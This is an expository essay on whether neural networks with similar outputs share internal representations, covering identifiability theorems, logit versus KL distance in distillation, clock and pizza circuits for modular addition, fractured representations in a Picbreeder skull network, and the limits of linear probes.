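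The four-animal networks have two labels, so they allow only one comparison, between "bird" and "fish". That comparison fixes one of the four hidden dimensions and leaves the other three free. Nielsen and colleagues also note that the theorem covers only the last hidden layer and that extending it to earlier layers is an open problem.

### Why nearly equal probabilities are not enough

Two separately trained networks almost never give exactly the same probabilities. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs:

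$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_k p(k \mid x) \log \frac{p(k \mid x)}{p'(k \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence between two networks' output distributions is zero only if the probabilities are identical. Each term is weighted by $p(k \mid x)$, so even a large disagreement about a very unlikely label adds little to the total. Nielsen and colleagues use this to construct pairs of networks with nearly equal outputs but very different hidden layers.

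A small version has four labels and a two-dimensional hidden layer. In both networks, D and E, each label's readout weight vector has length $\rho$ and points toward that label's pictures. The networks map the pictures to points in the hidden layer as follows.

| Picture | Position in network D | Position in network E |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Truck | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
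| Ship | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

In Network E, the positions of trucks and ships are swapped. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because a linear map that keeps cats and dogs in place must keep everything else in place too.

In both networks, a picture of a cat gets a score of $\rho$ for "cat", 0 for the two neighboring labels and $-\rho$ for the opposite label, which is "truck" in network D and "ship" in network E. With $\rho = 5$, both networks give "cat" a probability of 98.7%, and the KL divergence between their outputs is 0.033. With $\rho = 10$, the probability is 99.99% and the divergence is 0.0005. The two networks' probabilities for "truck" then differ by a factor of about 22,000, but both are so small that the difference has almost no effect on the divergence. As $\rho$ grows, the divergence approaches zero, while the pictures' internal representations don't change.

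Nielsen and colleagues simulated such pairs. As they lengthened the readout weights from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the mean canonical correlation between the hidden layers, which is 1 if they are linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

The same construction applies to training. The standard training loss for a classifier is the average of $-\log p$ for the correct label. Since both networks give the correct label a probability close to 1, both losses can be as close to zero as we like. So even perfect accuracy with almost complete confidence does not settle whether trucks are next to cats or opposite them. (The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar permutation to argue that true sentences don't settle what their words refer to.)

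Nielsen and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers from different random seeds, limiting the last hidden layer to two dimensions so that they could plot it. Pictures with the same label formed clusters. Cats were next to dogs and cars next to trucks in all ten networks, but airplanes were next to birds in only five. In four others, frogs lay between airplanes and birds. Two of the networks had almost equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but trucks lay between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. The canonical correlation between these two networks was 0.55.

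These networks perform similarly with different arrangements, but their probabilities are not nearly equal. The KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, thousands of times as large as in the example with $\rho = 10$. A two-dimensional layer also forces many arbitrary pairs of labels to be neighbors. The pairs that never separated were those that look most alike. In tests on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations.

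### Distances that restore the guarantee

Similar outputs can guarantee similar representations if the distance between outputs doesn't ignore unlikely labels. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that compares log-probabilities, scaled by how much each one varies, and takes the largest discrepancy. They also measure how far the last hidden layers are from matching, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the distance between outputs is at most $\varepsilon$, this mismatch is at most $2M\varepsilon$.

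The bound is therefore useful only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two hidden dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. For the two CIFAR-10 networks with different neighbors for "truck", the distance was about 1.55, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the logit distance, which is the root-mean-square difference between two networks' lists of scores after shifting each list to sum to zero. Between networks D and E it is $\rho\sqrt{2}$, which rises from 7.1 to 14.1 as $\rho$ goes from 5 to 10, while the KL divergence falls. If there are more labels than hidden dimensions, a small enough logit distance forces the last hidden layers to be almost linearly related. It also means that if a linear probe can read a concept from one network, another can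 approximately read it from the other.

The KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if no label's probability ever falls below some minimum $\tau$. In that case,

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

This is too weak to help much. If every label always has a probability of at least 0.001, a KL divergence of 0.0001 still allows a squared logit distance of 19.

The difference matters for distillation, in which a "student" network learns to copy the outputs of a "teacher". On an artificial task with seven labels, the teachers and all the students were 99.9% accurate. Students that minimized the KL divergence had a canonical correlation of only 0.58 with their teachers, compared with 0.999 for students that matched the scores. A second experiment used pictures of birds in 33 classes, and the birds also varied in attributes such as crest color. The teachers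 learned both the classes and the attributes, but the students learned only from the teachers' class outputs. The researchers then tested whether a linear probe could read the attributes from the last hidden layer.

| Network | Correct class | Attribute read correctly by a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student that minimized KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Student that minimized squared score differences | 92% | 72% |
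| Student that minimized absolute score differences | 92% | 75% |

A random guess at the attribute would be right 3% of the time, so the attribute, which was easy to read in the teachers, had almost disappeared from the students that minimized the KL divergence. Those students still classified birds slightly better than their teachers.

The probe tested only the ten-dimensional layer just before the output, so the attribute may still have been encoded in earlier layers or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The theory also may not explain the whole gap, because the students that matched the scores ended up closer to their teachers even in KL divergence, which means the other students could have minimized it further. Matching scores also has a drawback, since a student will copy a teacher's scores for unlikely labels even when they are just noise.

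### Is a rotated code the same code?

Someone could object that many of these differences are only notational. If we rotate a map, the towns are still the same distances apart, and the map still shows the same country. Perhaps networks with the same outputs have the same representations, written in different coordinates.

The objection is right about rotations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the transformations that researchers commonly treat as harmless. Reordering the units, or rotating or reflecting the hidden space, preserves every distance and angle between inputs. Enlarging the space uniformly preserves the angles and multiplies every distance by the same factor. After any of these changes, each animal still has the same nearest neighbors.

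An invertible linear map, which the identifiability theorem allows, can also change how similar two concepts are. In network A, such a map can move both fish from (0, 1) to (3, 1) in the first two units and leave the birds at (1, 0). The scores stay the same if "fish" still reads the second unit and "bird" now reads the first unit minus three times the second, but the cosine between birds and fish rises from 0 to 0.95. Invertible linear maps still preserve which inputs coincide, which steps are parallel and which concepts a linear probe can read.

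Klabunde and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether it matters if two representations differ by an invertible linear map. Some argue that the next linear layer could undo any such map, so it makes no difference to what the network does. Others reply that such maps affect training.

The four animals show why. Suppose we teach each network a new label, "sings", using only the canary. We add a readout whose weights are all zero and take one step of gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to the activity of the hidden unit it reads from. Each animal's "sings" score is then proportional to the dot product of its hidden activity with the canary's. If we choose the step size so that the canary scores 1, the scores are as follows.

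| Network | Canary | Robin | Salmon | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, or any rotation of A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A with the fish moved | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

All of these networks gave identical outputs before the lesson. Afterwards, network A extended "sings" to the robin, network B to no other animal, and network C mostly to the salmon. Moving the fish in network A made them score higher on "sings" than the canary. Only the rotation left the result unchanged. Further training on all four animals could correct these scores, but the other differences between the hidden layers clearly affected what the networks learned from the lesson.

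So the objection applies to rotations, reflections and changes of scale. It applies to other linear maps only for someone who doesn't care about distances and angles. It does not apply to the swap of trucks and ships between networks D and E, or to the differences between networks A, B and C, which no invertible linear map can remove.

Researchers often compare networks by testing how well the hidden activity of one predicts that of another. Braun and colleagues found that the result depended mainly on which class of solution each network belonged to, rather than on whether the two networks computed the same function. A good prediction is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute the same function.

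### Similarity for an observer and a purpose

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make the choice of harmless transformations explicit. They start with an observer who can use only a certain family of functions $V$, such as linear ones. The usable information in a representation $Z$ about something $Y$ is how much $Z$ reduces the observer's uncertainty:

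$$I_V(Z \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid Z)$$

Here $H_V(Y)$ is the lowest average prediction loss the observer can achieve without seeing $Z$, and $H_V(Y \mid Z)$ is the lowest after seeing it. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the task to the other, and representationally similar if neither adds usable information about the input to the other.

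By these definitions, networks A, B and C are functionally similar for telling birds from fish. A is not representationally similar to B or C, because they distinguish canaries from robins and A does not. Whether B and C are representationally similar depends on the observer. In network C, the step from robin to canary is the same as the step from trout to salmon. A linear map would keep those steps equal, but they differ in network B, so a linear observer can't reconstruct B from C, although an observer with a four-line lookup table can.

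Almudévar and Ortega tested the account on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. Allowing the observer more kinds of transformation never made two layers look less similar. The researchers also connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a simple trained link, to test whether one representation could replace the other. Layers that could reconstruct each other accurately could also replace each other, but many layers that could replace each other reconstructed each other poorly. We would expect this if networks can share what a task needs and differ in everything else. The tests covered only image classifiers, compared only networks of the same broad type and included no transformers.

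Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, goes further and argues that whether two trained models are "the same" is a convention, not a property of the models. Testing their behavior can't settle the question, because a finite test can prove that two models differ but not that they agree on every untested input. Comparing their internal structure can't either, because reordering or rotating a model's internals gives endless versions with the same behavior. The question matters legally because the European Union's AI Act requires companies to be able to identify and trace their AI systems. A compressed copy of a model may count as the same system under a standard that ignores small changes in behavior, but as a different one under a standard that compares weights.

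Glukhov considers the reply that companies could keep track of how they train their models. He answers that they would still need a rule for deciding when two training runs produce the same system. He recommends that anyone who compares models state which differences count.

That is good advice for any claim that two networks share a concept. But some internal facts don't depend on which of many equivalent descriptions we choose. Glukhov's examples are mostly reorderings, rotations and changes of scale. However we reorder or rotate the hidden units of network C, the canary stays closer to the salmon than to the robin.

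## How differently can networks that solve a whole task work inside?

Networks A, B and C were built by hand, but trained networks that solve a whole task can also differ inside. Researchers have studied this in two tasks small enough to check on every input: adding numbers on a clock face and coloring the pixels of one picture of a skull. The methods networks use for addition looked different but turned out to have a lot in common. In the skull task, two networks produce the same picture in very different ways.

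### Adding on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. This becomes a classification task if the input is a pair of numbers and the label is their modular sum. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible inputs and 113 labels. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of the pairs. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

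The networks soon labeled every training pair correctly but did badly on unseen pairs. Neither score changed much for thousands more passes through the training data. Then, after about 10,000 passes, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, an example of grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. It then combines the coordinates of $a$ and $b$ to get the coordinates of their sum:

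$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, it scores each possible answer $c$ by how close it is to that position, and adds up the scores from several circles:

$$z_c = \sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. With a single circle, the answers next to the correct one would score almost as high, leaving very little margin for error. The main network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the first circle, an answer that is 8 too high is next to the correct one and scores 0.998. But if all five circles count equally, that answer's total is only about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

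Interventions confirmed that the network uses these circles. Removing the five frequencies from its scores reduced its performance to chance, while removing everything else lowered its loss by 70%. Replacing the activity of 433 of the 512 hidden units with values from simple trigonometric formulas did not change its accuracy.

### What changed before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could trace when it had started using them. They removed those frequencies at different points in training and measured the effect on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the network was memorizing and did not depend on them. Over the next 8,000, removing them hurt performance more and more, although the intact network's accuracy on both training and unseen pairs stayed about the same. Weight decay removed the memorized answers only after this,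 and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

The network therefore changed how it produced its labels while its training accuracy stayed at 100%. Its low accuracy on unseen pairs was also misleading, because the network had already learned a general method before that accuracy rose.

Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty. With enough training data, the networks generalized without a delay after fitting that data.

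Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, explain why such a penalty favors a circle. A network with 97 labels could keep them all equally far apart by using 96 dimensions, while a circle needs only two. Using the additional dimensions lowers the main training loss by an amount that stays bounded as the number of labels grows, but the extra penalty on the weights grows in proportion to the number of labels. The circle is therefore the better solution when the penalty's strength is above a threshold, which falls as the number of labels rises. The theory describes a network with one circle, so it doesn't explain why the network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five.

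### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and described a second method in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They called the first method the clock, because it adds angles. The second, the pizza, takes the midpoint between two points on the circle.

On a 12-hour clock, the number 10 is at 300° clockwise from 12, and 3 is at 90°. To add 10 and 3, the clock method adds their angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The pizza method instead finds the midpoint of the straight line between 10 and 3. Here are the midpoints for several pairs.

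| Pair | Correct answer | Direction of midpoint from center | Distance from center (radius = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 8 and 5 | 1 | 195° | 0.71 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | none | 0 |

The first three midpoints lie on one line through the center. Doubling either of the line's angles, 15° or 195°, gives the position of 1, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the center. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the answers differ.

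With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks use several circles, which helps because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles. A clock network with three circles got every sum right.

The two methods also produce different scores:

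$$z_c^{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad z_c^{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The pizza formula has an extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the center, which makes the network less confident about 10 + 3 than about 12 + 1, although both sums are 1 on a 12-hour clock. When Zhong and colleagues isolated individual circles in a pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

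The two methods also represent the answer differently partway through the computation. In the clock method, every pair that adds up to 1 lands on the same point of a given circle, so that point can stand for "1". In the pizza method, the same pairs spread out along a line, and some lie closer to pairs with other answers than to each other.

Small changes in a network's design could switch it from one method to the other. The most important factor was attention, the part of a transformer that lets one input affect how much weight the network gives another. The clock method has to multiply its inputs, and attention makes that easier. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel, and others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves instead of circles.

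### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on.

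Each circle in a network narrows down the answer. The hidden units for that circle respond to a group of possible answers that are close together on it, and only the correct answer is in the group on every circle. The primes 59 and 113 have no smaller factors that could give exact remainders, so McCracken and colleagues call the method an approximate version of the theorem.

They tested the idea on networks with one to four layers. Across designs, most units in the first hidden layer followed a simple formula, the sum of a wave that depends on $a$ and a wave that depends on $b$. Replacing the units with such waves often left accuracy unchanged. The theory also predicts that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks fitted this prediction well. When the modulus was 66, which does have smaller factors, networks used the frequencies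 that give exact remainders more often than others.

Several of the same researchers followed up in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded one clock and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both, the first-layer activity for a given frequency formed a flat disc, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation. Averaging two points on a circle produces this shape, so the supposed clock was doing the same thing as the pizza at that layer.

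But a third design, which keeps the two inputs side by side instead of adding them, produced a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions:

$$\text{disc: } (\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b) \qquad \text{doughnut: } (\cos\theta_a,\ \sin\theta_a,\ \cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_b)$$

Here $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two numbers. Swapping $a$ and $b$ changes the doughnut coordinates but not the disc coordinates. A probe could therefore distinguish 3 + 10 from 10 + 3 in the doughnut but not in an exact disc. The correct label doesn't depend on which number comes first, so both designs can solve the whole task.

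The clock and pizza networks can share the disc and still produce different outputs, because later layers can use it differently. Zhong and colleagues found that the clock network's scores for correct answers depended much less on the distance between $a$ and $b$ than the pizza network's did.

McCracken and colleagues accept that one abstract algorithm can have very different implementations, much as two programs can search a network of roads in the same order but store their lists differently. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also notes that many circuits can implement a given algorithm. The abstract algorithm is enough to predict how many circles a network will need for a larger modulus. But we need the details of the implementation to predict which sums a network will get wrong if it loses a circle, or whether it keeps track of the order of its inputs.

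### Two networks, one skull

The addition networks at least share a general strategy, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that seem to share much less. Each draws a picture one pixel at a time. It takes the pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the center as input, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. At 256 by 256 pixels, the finished picture shows the network's outputs for all 65,536 inputs. We can also map any hidden unit by coloring each pixel by how active the unit is there.

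The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The site then made random changes to the parents' networks, such as altering a weight or adding a unit, to produce the next generation. Visitors usually chose whatever looked interesting rather than aiming for a particular picture. The skull's ancestors included a symmetrical pattern and, later, something like a face.

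To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it to reproduce the skull with gradient descent, the standard method. The resulting image looks the same as the original.

The hidden units look very different in the two networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units' maps are irregular patchworks, and the two sides of the skull don't match until the output layer.

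Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and watched how the picture changed. This can reveal differences between networks that produce the same picture. Suppose a pixel's brightness should equal its distance from a vertical line down the middle, where $x = 0$. One network computes $|x|$ and multiplies it by a weight of 1. Another computes $\max(-x, 0)$ for the left side and $\max(x, 0)$ for the right, each with its own weight of 1. Both produce the same picture, with a brightness of 0.5 at $x = -0.5$ and $x = 0.5$. Doubling the first network's weight raises the brightness to 1 at both points, but doubling one of the second network's weights raises it to 1 at only one of them.

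In the evolved skull network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or make one eye wink. Most such changes kept the picture symmetrical, and the skull was still recognizable even with one eye winking. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one concept with disconnected pieces, as in the example with a weight for each side. "Entangled" means that things that should vary independently affect each other, as when changing a person's hair color in a picture also changes the leaves behind them. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network represents each concept once, reuses it and keeps different concepts apart. They hypothesize that networks trained in the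 usual way, toward a fixed objective, tend to develop fractured and entangled representations.

### How much does the skull prove?

Coloring a picture is not classification, but we could turn the two networks into classifiers by labeling every pixel "light" or "dark" according to its brightness. They would agree on almost every pixel, and their hidden layers would be unchanged.

A bigger limitation is that the task did little to favor a representation of symmetry in the trained network. Training covered every pixel, so the network could learn the two sides separately without losing any accuracy. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might eventually unify the two sides, perhaps through something like grokking, but they leave that experiment to future work.

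The two networks also have different histories. People guided the evolved one, and people like symmetry. It grew from a small network, while the trained one started at full size, so the comparison can't show which of these differences matters. Kumar and colleagues point to an older experiment in which the same evolutionary method, given Picbreeder images as fixed targets, produced much larger networks than the originals. This suggests that having a fixed target matters more than whether the method is evolution or gradient descent, though a large network isn't necessarily a fractured one. The comparison does show that gradient descent did not find a much tidier solution that was available to it.

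The researchers may also have picked the most striking weight changes to show. They say they tried to present both networks in their best light, and they published a database of all the weight changes, so anyone can check. Still, the main evidence is how the pictures look, and whether a change looks "meaningful" is partly a matter of taste, while symmetry would be easier to measure.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network would look tidier in other coordinates, since rotating a hidden layer mixes its units without losing information. They used principal component analysis, which rotates the axes to line up with the directions in which the activity varies most. The maps became slightly more organized but remained far messier than the evolved network's. When the researchers varied the weights along random directions, which aren't tied to any particular set of axes, the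 evolved network's skull still changed in orderly ways, while the trained network's lost its shape. Networks that used only ReLU, the common function that replaces negative values with zero, were fractured too, so the evolved network's unusual mix of functions doesn't explain the fracturing.

They did not try every possible rotation, but no rotation could make a layer fully symmetrical if it wasn't already. If every unit in a layer has the same activity at mirrored pixels, then so does any weighted sum of those units, so a layer that is fully symmetrical in one set of coordinates is symmetrical in all of them. A rotation could still gather whatever symmetry the trained network has into a few units, so the objection is still partly valid.

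The hardest step is extending the hypothesis from a skull image to a language model. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, an early language model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as evidence of fracture, meaning that the model had separate ways of adding for different objects. GPT-4 later got such sums right. They say that it may have unified its methods, but that wider training could also have hidden the fracture. The hypothesis is therefore hard to test by behavior alone, because correct answers don't count against fracture even though wrong answers count as evidence for it.

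Looking inside a model doesn't always settle whether its method is unified, either. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of Anthropic's Claude, which added 36 and 59 partly by estimating "around 40" plus "around 50". They regard this as one of a collection of heuristics rather than a unified method of addition. Yet McCracken and colleagues count a similar method, in which several rough clues together single out the answer, as one algorithm. A method with many parts is fractured only if separate parts do the same job in different contexts.

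### Training a network to be more regular

If gradient descent tends to produce fractured internals, a different training objective might prevent it. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are UFOs Real?* with what they call unified factored organizers, or UFOs. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the skull study.

An organizer is a second network that tries to compress the first network's hidden activity into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The first network has to do its task while keeping its activity easy to compress:

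$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{organizer}}$$

$L_{\text{organizer}}$ is the reconstruction error and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The researchers rescale the activity first, so the network can't reduce this error just by making its activity smaller. They also train the organizer only on the activity it already reconstructs best. Otherwise, it might learn to reconstruct irregular patterns instead of discouraging them.

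Sheppard and colleagues first trained networks to draw a butterfly from Picbreeder. With an organizer, the hidden units became more symmetrical and more of them reflected the butterfly's main shape. But the results varied with the random seed, and the networks shown drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. One version also had many redundant units. Copies of the same pattern are easy to compress, so a compressible network may not be unified. Kumar and colleagues had warned that the most compressed version of a skull might not capture how its mouth could open.

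In the second experiment, transformers learned division modulo 97 from half of the 9,312 possible problems, and the researchers counted the training steps until accuracy on the other half reached 99%. All the networks used weight decay, and those with weight decay alone took a median of 98,000 steps over eight runs. The following table gives the medians with four types of organizer, each trained in three ways.

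| What the organizer compresses | Trained on the most regular activity | Trained on all activity | Random and never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | only 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| All attention weights for one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |
| Each hidden unit across problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| A whole hidden layer for one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |

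The best organizer made grokking about 12 times faster. Some of the gain doesn't depend on the organizer learning anything, because even a random one made grokking two to three times faster in two of the four cases. Training the organizer on the most regular activity worked best in every case.

These figures count training steps rather than computing time, and each step takes more computation with an organizer. The researchers chose the settings by trial and error. The method has been tested only on small networks, and the version that gave the 12-fold gain needs a fixed place for every possible input, which is impractical for large tasks.

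The experiment shows that encouraging regular activity can help a network find a general solution sooner. But the network trained with weight decay alone, without an organizer, also developed highly regular patterns by the time it grokked. This is evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, that gradient descent toward a fixed goal always leaves a network fractured. Networks trained with neither weight decay nor an organizer still grokked, but took a median of 1.255 million steps.

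### Fracture at the edge of knowledge

Kumar and colleagues predicted that fracture would harm a network's behavior most where training data are scarce, especially at the edges of human knowledge. If language models failed to apply general principles there, they should handle new material clumsily.

Mathematics has since become a good place to look for it. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refuted two standard assumptions about how long certain basic computing problems must take. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers then simplified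 and strengthened it.

Some of this work involved new ideas, not just known methods applied at great speed. OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of approximate solutions. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

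These results are strong evidence against general clumsiness at the frontier, at least in mathematics. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that mathematics is an unusually favorable case, because its basic methods are well documented and a computer can check a finished proof, which it can't do for new art or a new scientific hypothesis.

The proofs do not show how the models work inside. A proof is equally correct whether the network that found it represents each mathematical concept once or in a hundred disconnected pieces, just as the two skulls look the same. If these models are fractured, that has not stopped them from solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

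## What does it show when a concept can be read out of a network?

Correct answers don't reveal how a network works inside, so researchers also examine its hidden activity, usually with a probe. A high probe score shows that a concept can be read from that activity, but not that the network uses the concept. Showing that the network uses it requires an intervention, and even a successful intervention can be misleading.

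### Training and scoring a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, describe the basic method. They run labeled examples through a finished network and record the activity $h$ of one hidden layer. They then train a small classifier on that activity:

$$\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Training adjusts only the probe's parameters, $W$ and $b$, not the network's. The probe's score is its accuracy on examples outside its training set.

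When they probed ResNet-50 for the labels of ImageNet pictures, the probe after the first block of layers got 94% of them wrong. The probe after the last block got only 31% wrong. This may suggest that later layers know more about the label, but that is impossible, because each layer receives only what the previous one passes on. If $Y$ is the label, $X$ the picture, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ two successive layers, then the information $I$ that each contains about the label can only shrink:

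$$I(Y; H_2) \le I(Y; H_1) \le I(Y; X)$$

The later layers put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. A probe's score therefore measures format rather than content.

Some of this improvement doesn't require training. Alain and Bengio put probes into a small digit-recognition network before training it, when all its weights were random. The random layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A probe's 98% accuracy at reading digits may therefore not be evidence that the network has learned anything.

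### Control tasks

A probe can also do some of the learning itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from an early language model called ELMo. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. "Cat" might always have tag 12, for example, and "ran" tag 37. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They call the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity:

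$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes identified parts of speech almost equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned random tags nearly as well as real ones. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe scored 92.3% on the real version and 93.0% on a random one.

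Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes individual words easier to recognize.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task's random tags are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its random tag never changes. Memorization is therefore the ideal solution to the control task, but it can't fully solve the real one. So low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorized its answers, but not that it did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, interprets low selectivity with the same caution.

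### Concepts the network doesn't need

Even a selective probe can find a concept that is useless to the network. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence may imply the other. In one experiment, they trained some networks only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose the right answer. They trained other networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, then probed both groups for tense on new sentences.

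In the simplest type of network, the probe scored 82.2% after past-tense training and 82.4% after mixed training (chance is 50%). More complex networks gave similar results, as did experiments that held constant whether the subject or the object was singular.

Most of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors instead, the probe's score for tense fell to about 61%, and again barely differed between the two kinds of training.

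The software that sorted the sentences by tense wasn't perfect, so a few present-tense pairs may have slipped in. An artificial task avoids this problem. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters *a* and *b*, and the correct answer was "yes" if both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. The *c* had nothing to do with the answer, but a probe still detected its presence well above chance. It was harder to detect in networks with fewer hidden units, which have less room for useless information.

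### Erasing a concept

Removing a concept is a more direct test of whether a network uses it. Network A, from the first section, places two dots at (2, 0), three dots at (3, 0), two fingers at (2, 4) and three fingers at (3, 4). It outputs "three" when $5x + y - 14.5$ is positive. A probe can perfectly read the number from $x$ and whether the picture shows dots or fingers from $y$.

We erase the number by setting $x$ to its average, 2.5, for every picture. The scores become −2 for both pictures of dots and 2 for both pictures of fingers, so the network mislabels half the pictures. If we instead set $y$ to its average, 2, the scores are −2.5 for twos and 2.5 for threes, and every label is still correct. Both concepts can be read out equally well, but correct labels depend only on the number.

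Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none beat a constant guess. They then checked how well BERT could still identify the words in a sentence. Before any removal, its accuracy was about 94%, partly because the words were in its input. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

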